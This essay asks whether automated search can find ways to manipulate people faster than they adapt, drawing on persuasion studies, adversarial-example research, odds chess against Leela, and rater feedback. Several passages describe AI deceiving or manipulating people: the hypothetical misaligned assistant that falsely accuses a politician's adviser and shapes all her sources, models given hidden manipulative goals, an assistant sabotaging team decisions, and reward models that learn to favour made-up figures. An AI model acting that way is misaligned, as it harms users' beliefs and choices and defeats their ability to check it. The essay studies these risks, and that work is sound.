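The company's rule has a serious drawback because it makes people refuse whatever they find suspicious. Procedures can have them check it instead. A clerk who gets an email from her director asking her to pay a new supplier could wait until the next day, ring the director on a number she already has, or ask a colleague to approve the payment too. She doesn't have to recognise the trick, or even remember her training if the payment system enforces the procedure.

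Suppose a phone call always reveals whether a request is honest, and the time and trouble of making it count as a loss of 0.19. For the same 10,000 requests, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Manipulative requests that succeed | Honest requests lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Refuse whatever the rule stops | 5 | 1,980 | 7,825 |
| Two people apply the rule independently, and both must accept | 0.25 on average | 3,564 | 6,331 |
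| Phone about everything | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Phone about whatever the rule stops | 5 | 0 | 9,411 |

Phoning to check suspicious requests does far better than anything else in the table. Refusing requests on crude suspicion is too costly, but the same suspicion is a good reason to phone. Requiring two people to agree does worst, because either can block an honest request. It would make more sense for payments large enough to ruin the company.

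Waiting before acting on a request lets a sense of urgency fade and gives warnings time to arrive, but it delays honest requests that really are urgent, and it achieves little if the manipulator can use the time to supply more false evidence. Involving a second person adds little if the same email convinces both people, or if each relies on the other to be careful.

A phone call helps only if the attacker doesn't control the answer. Similarly, Sperber and colleagues argue that a belief's popularity is good evidence for it only if people came to believe it independently, and often they all got it from one source. People tend to notice this problem in conversation but miss it when an idea has spread through a whole population.

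Institutions can organise such checks on a larger scale. Courts have rules for examining evidence and questioning witnesses, and scientific journals ask other researchers to review papers. Sperber and colleagues think these arrangements can work better than individual vigilance, though they can also be inadequate or corrupt. Alexander gives the example of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until many others have confirmed them. He defends these doctors because many medical studies turn out to be wrong, but their patients wait longer for treatments that work.

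### A source that has earned trust

All these defences are weaker against a source that people have good reason to trust. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, the AI researcher Beth Barnes takes a position close to Mercier's. She accepts an evolutionary argument that an untrusted stranger shouldn't be able to change people's behaviour in important ways through a short conversation, but she worries about long relationships. Political canvassers seem to change few minds, while friends and partners probably have much more influence. No campaign can supply every voter with a new friend, but an AI company might be able to.

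Barnes describes two such products. A companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over some months and affects the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, except that whoever controls the bot can choose the opinions. An assistant bot gives correct and useful answers about daily life, which users can check. They then ask it questions whose answers they can't check, and let it summarise the news for them.

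She gave each product about a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. To count as a success, a product had to work on about half of the people who used it. She called these estimates "very made-up numbers".

An assistant could mislead people even if nobody intended it to. In one of Barnes's scenarios, users give the best feedback to answers that argue strongly for the opinion they already hold and weakly for the other side, so training produces more of these answers. Users can't protect themselves by checking the answers against their existing beliefs, because the answers agree with those beliefs.

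Trust goes wrong when people extend it from questions they can check to questions they can't. Hundreds of correct answers about trains and tax forms show that an assistant is competent. They are much weaker evidence that it will be honest about an election, because an assistant designed to mislead people about elections would get the trains right too. Alexander's point about convincing arguments applies here as well, since people can't use a good record to tell an honest source from a dishonest one if both would have that record.

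People may still have strong incentives to trust the assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, imagines a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI helps limit the political damage, so she learns to listen to it. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, a think-tank report, constituents' emails and a remark by her chief of staff all seem to support the accusation. When she asks the AI for evidence against it, she gets the weakest counterarguments available. Waiting and consulting other people don't protect her, because the AI has influenced all of her sources.

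The post also argues that people who stop to verify everything will lose out to competitors who don't. The threshold from the earlier example, b/(b + c), shows why people lose more by distrusting an assistant as it improves. If honest advice becomes ten times as valuable and the harm from deception stays the same, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. A sensible person who couldn't check individual answers could then go on trusting an assistant that deceives her a quarter of the time.

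The politician's story is an illustration, and the post deliberately assumes a bad case, in which very capable AI systems try hard to deceive people and may cooperate with each other. It suggests setting rival systems to catch each other's lies and preventing copies of one system from sharing a large memory across a government. Both measures would make a second opinion more independent, although the politician might not know which system to believe if they disagreed.

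Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't think people should worry about AI persuasion, though he admitted that he knows little about language models. His main reason is that attention is scarce. The internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read, so another thousand pieces of propaganda will mostly go unread. This is a good reply to fears about floods of fake articles, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that people choose to consult every day. The assistant already has their attention, and their trust gets it past the checks that Mercier relies on.

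### What remains of the two premises

People refuse many tricks they have never met because the claim is odd or the sender is a stranger, so resistance doesn't always require prior exposure. Procedures offer more protection, and that protection can carry over to new exploits. For example, a phone call to the director can defeat a fake payment request however the attacker words it. The attacker then has to control the phone as well as the email, which leaves fewer exploits for an automated search to find.

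These defences work best when someone asks for a definite action, such as a payment, and an independent person can easily confirm the request. They protect much less against an exploit that fits what people already believe, comes from a source they trust and concerns something they can't check. A program that keeps whatever works could favour such exploits without anybody planning it, because general defences let them through. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal can still get a second opinion, but doing so for every answer would use up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

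## How quickly can automated search find what works on people?

An automated search program has to test variants to find out what works on people, and each test takes time or money. It can test them directly on real people or on a model of people first, or its developers can retrain it on the reactions it gets. The time and money required differ so much between these methods that search may be fast with one and slow with another.

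### Trying variants on live people

Upworthy's headline tests were a form of live search in which each trial showed one headline to one visitor. A trial took seconds and cost almost nothing, because the visitor had come to the site anyway. But each trial revealed very little, because so few visitors clicked.

The smaller an effect is, the more trials a search needs to detect it. Under the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an editor needs about 1,800 views of each headline to have an 80 percent chance of telling a click rate of 0.92 percent from one of 0.21 percent. The editor needs over two million views of each to have the same chance of detecting the 2.3 percent gain from one more negative word. Upworthy's average test had about 16,600 views, usually split among four or five headlines, so its editors could detect a large difference in a single test but not a small improvement.

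Trials that involve a conversation cost more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid British participants about £12 an hour to discuss political issues by text with a human or an AI. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes, so a typical trial cost about £2.80.

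The margins of error in these experiments imply that people's final ratings varied by around 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two approaches takes about 250 conversations with each and costs £1,400 in total. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,300 with each and costs £35,000. The search can be quick because many conversations can run at once, but this doesn't reduce the total cost.

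Every failed attempt in a live search also exposes the attacker, because some of the people who see through it will complain or warn others. If the attacker searches using a model of people instead, the public can't react until the search is over.

### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used such a model to influence people in three simple games. They proceeded in three steps:

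1. They recorded how people played when nobody was trying to influence them. They then fitted a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from what had happened so far.
2. They froze this network and trained a second program against it. The second program controlled part of the game and scored points whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted.
3. They tested the trained program on new people, whom they recruited online.

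In the first game, players repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The program had to make them prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to assign rewards to the target early on. Once a player had settled there, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the player wouldn't find them. Some players tried the other square once, got nothing and went back to the target, and the program placed a reward on the other square just after they left.

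In the second game, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no data on how the current player was doing. It spread the rare shapes through the game but put more near the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes.

In the third game, which was about trust, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could give any part of it to the program. The amount given tripled, and the program decided how much to return. When the researchers trained the program to keep as much as possible, it began by returning a lot, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. They also trained a version to make both sides' earnings equal.

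| Game | People behind the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust, for profit | 232 | 209 | Program earned significantly more than with random repayments |
| Trust, for fairness | The same 232 | 155 | Gap between the two sides' earnings was significantly smaller |

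The two trust programs show the main attraction of this method. Once the researchers had a model of how people invest, they could train a program for a new purpose without collecting more training data, and they needed new people only for the final test.

Practising on a model also allows far more trials. For the game with two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 versions of the training settings at nine stages, with 2,000 simulated games each time, or 324,000 games just to pick the best program. At the 40 cents they paid each participant, using human players would have cost about $130,000 before any winnings. The researchers thought training directly on people was unfeasible because people respond slowly and the training needs so many examples.

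However, the program can only learn what the model gets right. Simulated players chose the target square 76.4 percent of the time, and about a quarter of the program's influence disappeared when it was used on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. A strategy that works on one kind of learner may also hardly work on another. When the researchers trained a program against a simple learning algorithm and tested it on the model of human players, the target's share was only 58.1 percent.

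*Learning to Lie* (2025) reports a similar result for teams of people who had an AI assistant. The assistant did not interfere for ten rounds, then tried to damage the teams' decisions for fifteen. When its attack used a model learned from data, the scores of 13 teams fell significantly below the level projected from the first ten rounds. The scores of 12 other teams also fell when the attack used a psychological theory of how people come to trust advice, but that fall could have been chance. A better model seems to have made the attack more effective, although comparing scores with a projection can't rule out that tiredness also made teams worse.

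### Can a language model stand in for the public?

A person in an argument can respond in many more ways than a person picking squares, who has only two options. The obvious shortcut is to have a language model play the person. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, checked how well this works by asking people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. Roughly half barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

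Language models imitating people didn't reproduce this pattern. Another language model scored the conversations from 0 to 100 for how human the person's side seemed, and gave the imitations about 65 and real people 80. Which AI persuaders appeared best also depended on which imitation they were tested on. An attacker who searched against a poor imitation could find messages that persuade language models but not people.

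Moore and colleagues then built a better stand-in for real people. It keeps a network of related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans and whether social media make people stupid, and adjusts them after each message. A language model judge gave it a score of 81, about the same as real people, but the judge may have missed differences that a person would notice, and the network covered only 27 topics. Still, imitations may soon improve enough that their weakness no longer protects people.

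### Images and sounds

Some searches use no data about people. A program can calculate small changes to a picture that make image-recognition software mistake it for something else. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that such changes also affect people who have only a short time to look.

To rule out the possibility that the changes had simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers sometimes offered people two answers that were both wrong. People still leaned towards the answer the program had aimed for. The lean was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This doesn't prove that thinking longer protects people, because the quick answers may have come from those who felt surest.

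Image-recognition software is an imperfect guide to what people see. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people sorted images generated with such software, choosing between two categories each time. They agreed with the software 67.3 percent of the time and with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so their agreement with the software was 17.3 points above chance, a little over half the 31.3-point margin for their agreement with each other.

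In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) report that people can be made to mishear a surprising amount of natural speech. Gwern.net lists the paper with similar work in its *'adversarial examples (human)' directory*.

These results make it more plausible that a search can find weaknesses in people that nobody would have guessed. But briefly misperceiving a picture is very different from believing a false story, and people can usually look again.

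### Training on people's reactions

Preference training, the familiar form of reinforcement learning on human reactions, changes the program itself, so the program can improve at a whole kind of task instead of finding one message that works. Programs are trained less often on changes in people's beliefs than on raters' approval.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This search during the conversation came close to full reinforcement learning, but the chatbot didn't learn from the choices.

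The persuasive conversations in these experiments lasted nine minutes on average. At that length, people spent about 8,400 hours producing the data for the reward model. At £12 an hour, the rate paid in the 2026 experiments, their time would cost roughly £100,000. After that, scoring another reply requires only computing. Conversations averaged seven turns, so in a typical one the reward model scored at least 84 candidate replies, of which the person saw only seven.

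Across three experiments with 76,977 British participants, the researchers compared this method with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26, could be chance |
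| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual person | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 |

The reward model needed tens of thousands of conversations, and it helped open models about as much as a written instruction to use facts helped models already told to be persuasive. It helped commercial models much less. The researchers suspect that the 12 replies these models wrote were rather similar, which left little to choose from, since a search can only find tricks that appear in its candidates.

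Both methods increased the number of factual claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades mainly through information. A recent version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 with other instructions. The reward model added only about 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims would explain about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point gain.

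This calculation is crude, because one well-chosen claim may persuade people more than several dull ones. But it is consistent with the reward model having learned to favor something besides the number of facts, which could be clearer writing or something people would object to if they noticed it. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### How persuasive current systems are

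*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and estimated AI's advantage at 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. This is some evidence that AI systems had not yet found powerful new exploits, since we might expect such exploits to make them much more persuasive than human experts.

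That result is already out of date because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the twelve also used a single written message instead of a conversation.

In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more persuasive than every group of humans tested. They shifted opinions 8.2 points more than random online workers, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, people donated 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI than after talking to a canvasser.

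The researchers told these models to give plenty of information but did not train them to persuade for the experiment. The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to the debaters' length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

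Whether this counts as an exploit depends on why making many claims persuades people. If each claim gives them another good reason, they are being sensible. Hackenburg and colleagues mention two other possibilities. A long list may be more likely to include the argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the position is strong. If people are judging by the number, a persuader could convince them with many weak or false claims.

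Worryingly, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people whose persuader made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel they had been lied to. But burying an opponent in facts is an old debating technique that elite debaters train to use, and the AI does it faster.

Deliberate manipulation has been less impressive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions. On political topics, 30.3 percent of the first model's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's.

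Both models usually changed more minds than a set of printed arguments did, though not on health. The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference, but it helped on some measures, such as strengthening people's existing preference between two investments. In the political conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacking an outside group and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are weak and may have other causes.

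People may have adapted to appeals to guilt and fear, which they have met all their lives, or those tactics may never have worked well in a chat with a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics that researchers had already named, so their study couldn't have found a new one.

### Did anyone test the same people again?

Several of these studies contacted people again, mostly to see whether the effect had lasted. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

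To measure adaptation, researchers would have to use the same approach on the same people several times and see whether it worked less well. Many participants in the 2026 experiments had more than one conversation with a persuader, but each conversation within a study was on a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these repeated conversations when comparing humans with AI, and found that AI already had an advantage in people's first session. They leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Hölbling and colleagues likewise call for studies that follow people over time and look for habituation, a gradual weakening of the response.

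The best evidence on AI persuasion provides almost no information about how fast people get used to it. A 13-point effect in the first conversation might shrink to 3 points by the tenth, or grow as people come to rely on the system.

### Why search may be slower than it looks

Automated search is harder on people than on simulations because nobody can copy a human mind, reset it or question it a million times. Dezfouli and colleagues could start 2,000 simulated players from the same state and watch each one respond. A real person remembers what has already been tried on her. If a second approach works, the first may have contributed, and nobody can erase her memory to test them in the opposite order. This matters less in chess, where an engine tuned against humans gets a clear result from every game.

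An attacker who wants to fool people in general can get around this limit by trying each approach on a different group. The limit is more serious for tricks tailored to one person, who can't supply enough trials. This may help explain why information about the person added only 0.43 points. But the chatbots had only a few facts and a short statement of opinion, and an assistant that someone uses every day would have far more.

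The sceptic can also doubt that small effects add up. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. On the same curve, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in total, and few people will sit through that many without being paid. Most of the effect then fades within a year. But that fading offers little protection when a single decision does the damage, such as a payment or a vote the next morning.

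The last objection is that people who change their minds because of good evidence haven't been fooled. Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinions move, and a well-informed person's opinion might move just as far. To prove that an AI had used an exploit, researchers would have to show that people would have rejected its case if they had judged it well. One way to test this is to explain afterwards which claims were false and see whether people change their minds back.

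### How many new exploits has it found?

So far, no one has clearly documented an automated search finding a new tactic for changing people's beliefs about the real world. The best candidate is the reward model that picked chatbots' replies, because it learned from people's reactions instead of following a list of known tactics. But its gains in persuasion came with more claims and less accuracy, and human persuaders discovered both tactics long ago.

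By a generous count, programs have found three new tricks that work on people in the laboratory. They found how to hide rewards from people choosing between two squares, how to time rare shapes so that people made more mistakes, and how to alter pictures so that people misread them at a glance. A program also found a strategy that worked in the trust game, but it was a very old confidence trick. The program worked it out from the choices of 232 people without anybody describing it, which is impressive as search.

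The first of the three would not belong in a strict count, because the two squares held equal numbers of rewards and the players lost at most a few cents by preferring one. None of the three would help anyone sell a fake investment.

The low number is weak evidence that few exploits remain to be found, because hardly any published study has looked for new ones. Researchers mostly test strategies they have already named. A company that found a new exploit by experimenting on its own users would have little reason to announce it. Nobody yet knows how many new exploits automated search would produce in a month, and the claim that search outpaces resistance depends on that rate.

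## How fast do chess players adapt to an engine tuned to beat humans?

Researchers have hardly ever measured how people cope with the same AI persuader over many encounters, but chess players' repeated games against the same bots provide a similar test. In November 2023, the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, put a version on the free website Lichess that starts each game without one of its knights (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). Other versions start without a rook, a queen or several pieces. These bots had played a million games by 6 December 2025, almost 700,000 of them without a queen, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers. Kaufman isn't a neutral source, but anyone can look up the games.

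Chess traps are exploits too, but players who fall for one usually find out within minutes, and they can try again straight away.

### How to win without a queen

A player who gives odds starts with a piece missing so that a weaker opponent has a fair chance. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* values a queen at 9 points, a rook at 4.6 and a knight at 3. Against perfect play, a side missing its queen loses, and a side missing a rook or knight almost certainly loses too.

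Ordinary engines play these positions badly because they judge each move by the best possible reply. If every move loses to the best reply, little in their evaluation favors the one that most people would answer wrongly. They also accept even exchanges of pieces, which make the missing queen matter more. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

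The developers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent were the weaker player. In 2024 they retrained Leela's neural network on games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). According to Kolby McGowan, a developer who posted in Kaufman's thread, the two sides never swap colours in these training games. The network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how people tend to respond with the other. The team now generates at least 400,000 games for a new network.

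The next improvement changed how Leela searches the tree of possible continuations before each move. An ordinary search concentrates more on the opponent's best replies the longer it runs. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a version that freezes the mix of replies after a set number of visits, so the rest of the search still includes human-like mistakes by the opponent. Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

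| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Beyond a certain point, ordinary search played worse as it searched more, because it found the replies that defeated its own traps and stopped setting them. Joshi adds that the new method gained the bots about 150 Elo rating points against people online. A gain of that size would cut an evenly matched opponent's score from 50 percent to about 30.

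Any top engine calculates far better than a human, so a loss to Leela doesn't prove that it found a human weakness. But strength alone clearly doesn't explain Leela's results. In Restrepo's forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), M. Ansari reports that he beat another engine, Stockfish, 10–0 in one-minute games when it started without a queen. He then played five five-minute games against Leela at the same odds, losing four and drawing one. Kaufman pointed out that this contrast is exaggerated because Lichess limits Stockfish's search.

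Tuning an engine against bots that imitate humans also transfers well to games against people. Kaufman finds little difference between giving odds to a human and to a human-like bot of the same strength, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' program worked less well on real people than on simulated ones. Chess may transfer better because developers can train the bots on large collections of human games.

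### How strong players fared

In a 3+2 game, each side gets three minutes plus two seconds per move. Most of these results come from Kaufman's posts, including *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025). All the players are grandmasters, and Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best in the world at fast chess.

| Player | Leela's handicap | Time | Date | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
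| Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | 1+0 | March 2025 | 2 out of 4, then won an extra game |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | May 2025 | 2 out of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | Mid-2025 | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Andrey Belozerov | Queen | 3+2 | March 2025 | 0.5 out of 15 |
| Danny Gormally | Rook | 5+3 | By April 2025 | 1 out of 30 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 2024 | 3 out of 18 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | Before March 2025 | 4.5 out of 8 |

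Belozerov's result is hard to explain. Kaufman estimated that a player with an international rating of about 2350 would break even at queen odds at this speed, and Belozerov was rated 2400. If he had an even chance in each game, he would score that badly in fewer than one in ten thousand matches. Orichess88, whose rating was slightly lower, won nine games in a row at 2+3. Another forum member suggested that odds chess is almost a different game, so a normal rating may be a poor guide to skill at it.

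Extra time helps people a great deal. In early 2024 the bot without a knight played at a Lichess rating of about 2800 in games of 5+5 or slower, 3000 in blitz (3+2 to 5+3) and over 3400 at 1+1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By contrast, in grandmaster Matthew Sadler's figures from April 2024, the bot scored 92 or 93 percent at every speed when it started without its queenside knight. But different people may have played at each speed, and his totals don't adjust for that.

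Kaufman thought that a time control of 10+5 would make a fair match for Nakamura at knight odds. Someone replied that this seemed too optimistic, because it implied an improvement of 338 Elo points over Nakamura's result at 3+2. Even with plenty of time, strong players may no longer be able to count on winning at larger odds. In November 2025, 19 of them played in Jerusalem with 90 minutes each, mostly against the bot without a rook, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master the win.

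*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts scores by the human player's rating across 14 larger handicaps, such as a missing queen and rook. The author suspects that the results overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing keep playing. Leela also moves quickly, and many people match its pace when they would do better to take more time. One person played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for players rated between 1400 and 1499.

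### What successful players changed

Three weeks after his first five games, Ansari wrote in Restrepo's thread that he was doing well at slower speeds but still found one-minute games extremely hard. He had begun to make moves that a good player would normally avoid, such as swapping a bishop for a knight when it didn't help his position, or a rook for a bishop. He would even let Leela trap his queen if that left him with a simple winning position. When Leela made a dubious move, he now looked for a safe reply instead of trying to punish it.

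ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master who blogs on Lichess, reached similar conclusions in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. He and his club friends repeatedly lost with an extra queen, then won a few games once they switched to a 3+2 time control, stayed calm, kept the position open and exchanged pieces. Kaufman agrees that good players improve with experience. He attributes the improvement to careful play and simplification, and doubts that they find a system for beating the bot.

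This advice spread quickly through forums, blogs and videos. The queen-odds bot was playing about 7,000 games a day in March 2025, when the popular streamer Levy Rozman beat it 3–2 at 5+3. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess blog post, explains that Leela retreats pieces to avoid exchanges and chooses pawn structures that people rarely see.

Knowing to avoid closed positions and exchange pieces isn't enough to beat Leela. ArnieChipmunk recounts that Nakamura said during his knight-odds match that he wanted to do both but couldn't. The advice is easier to follow when the handicap is larger. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela within about ten games, in 40 minutes, when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter credited general tips from chess books, such as trading when ahead. Those tips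 are much older than Leela, so here resistance did carry over from earlier learning.

Pablo Restrepo, who started the forum thread, locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares until the game was drawn, which is the opposite of what most players recommend. His Lichess rating was only about 2080, but he drew five of his 14 rook-odds games at 3+2, as many as Nakamura did, and lost the other nine.

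### The same players over time

A first win after a long losing run is weak evidence of learning. One player, rated about 2100 on Lichess, needed more than 50 games at 1+1 to beat the queen-odds bot once. Someone with a constant 2 percent chance of winning each game would take 50 games on average to do the same. Players can also miss the pattern in their losses. This one could compete at 3+2, but at the faster 1+1 felt that each defeat came from one silly mistake, even after ten defeats in a row.

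Another player, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first couple of games at 5+3 and kept playing until their total score passed 50 percent, which took about 70 games. The player describes slowly figuring the bot out. But someone who has an even chance in every game and plays until they are ahead will also pass 50 percent eventually, even without improving.

The master known as wateenellende scored just under 40 percent over about a hundred one-minute games at queen odds, when the previous best was about 25 percent, but his average was falling by then. Two copies of the queen-odds leaderboard in Restrepo's thread, posted about eight hours apart, look more encouraging. Four of the twelve players in the first copy had played more games by the second, and their ratings rose by 4, 5, 50 and 88 points. But the second copy lists only ten players, so the rating of either missing player could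 have fallen.

ArnieChipmunk provides the clearest evidence of learning, because he describes how he corrected specific mistakes. Playing White, he beat the bot that starts without a rook after almost 100 attempts, and then the one that starts without a knight after 150. Winning with Black took almost 1,000 games. He noticed that Leela kept reaching the same endgame, which he should have won in theory but kept misplaying. Over many attempts he learned to bring his rook forward early and put his pawns on dark squares, and he eventually won. He scored only about 1 percent overall, but he had resigned most of those games within a few moves because he didn't get the opening he wanted.

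Kaufman set up a more controlled test in early 2026, offering $300 to the first strong, titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. It scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. More than 400 games later, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, despite losing on his first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Xiong said that many earlier one-minute games against the full queen-odds bot had helped him. What he learned may have carried over from one handicap to another, although he is also far stronger than most of those who failed.

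I roughly estimate that a good player with a few minutes to think can learn to cope with an engine that starts without its queen within tens of games, or perhaps ten hours of play. When the engine gives up only a knight, hundreds of games may help very little.

### The bots improved too

While people practised, the developers kept making the bots stronger. They added search-contempt in February 2025 and a new queen-odds network in August. In December they switched to a larger network, which was about 50 Elo points stronger in tests against other bots. Kaufman gives no figure for the August change, but the other gains add up to roughly 200 points. A player who broke even at the start of the year and learned nothing would have scored about 24 percent by the end.

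Ansari's record shows how hard it is to measure a player's progress when the bot keeps changing. By December he had played about 1,400 games and won roughly 20 percent. He said he had become much better at spotting stalemate tricks, in which Leela gets a draw by leaving itself no legal move. But his total combines games against several versions of the bot at several speeds, so it can't show whether he was winning more often than in April. The scores published in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* can't show whether individual players improved either, because they group games by rating and don't follow each player over time.

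Leela doesn't learn from its opponents between upgrades. In Kaufman's thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), one player describes reusing seven opening moves from earlier games because the bot kept giving the same replies. ArnieChipmunk's endgame worked for the same reason. A program that updated itself after every game, or studied each opponent's past mistakes, could take this defence away.

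### Clearer feedback than persuasion gives

Chess players get clear feedback on their mistakes, which targets of persuasion usually lack. They know when they have been checkmated, and they can use another engine afterwards to find the losing move, as ArnieChipmunk did. The feedback still has gaps. Ansari noticed that after his wins the site often rated both sides' play as 99 percent accurate. Kaufman thinks the site's formula leaves out positions in which one side is more than ten pawns ahead, which would exclude much of a queen-odds game that a human is winning.

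These players also chose to face the bot, knew it was trying to trick them and often had decades of practice at chess. Most people who talk to a persuasive AI system have none of those advantages. But they can end the conversation if they doubt a sales pitch, whereas a player with an extra queen still has to find dozens of good moves in a row.

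## Do the people who rate AI answers see enough to adapt?

A rater who prefers the worse of two AI answers may never discover the mistake, unlike a chess player who walks into a trap. The rater's mistake can also do more damage than a lost game, because developers train chatbots to give the kinds of answers raters prefer.

### From one judgment to a trained model

Suppose a rater has a few minutes to compare two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A explains that the evidence for a treatment is mixed, while answer B states that 83 percent of patients recover, a figure the chatbot made up. The rater finds B more helpful and picks it.

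The developer adds this choice to the collection that trains the reward model. If s_A and s_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If raters choose answers with invented figures over careful ones 70 percent of the time, the formula fits their choices best when the answers with invented figures score about 0.85 higher. The chatbot is then trained to score higher on thousands of other questions, and precise-looking figures become more common in its answers, including on subjects the raters never considered.

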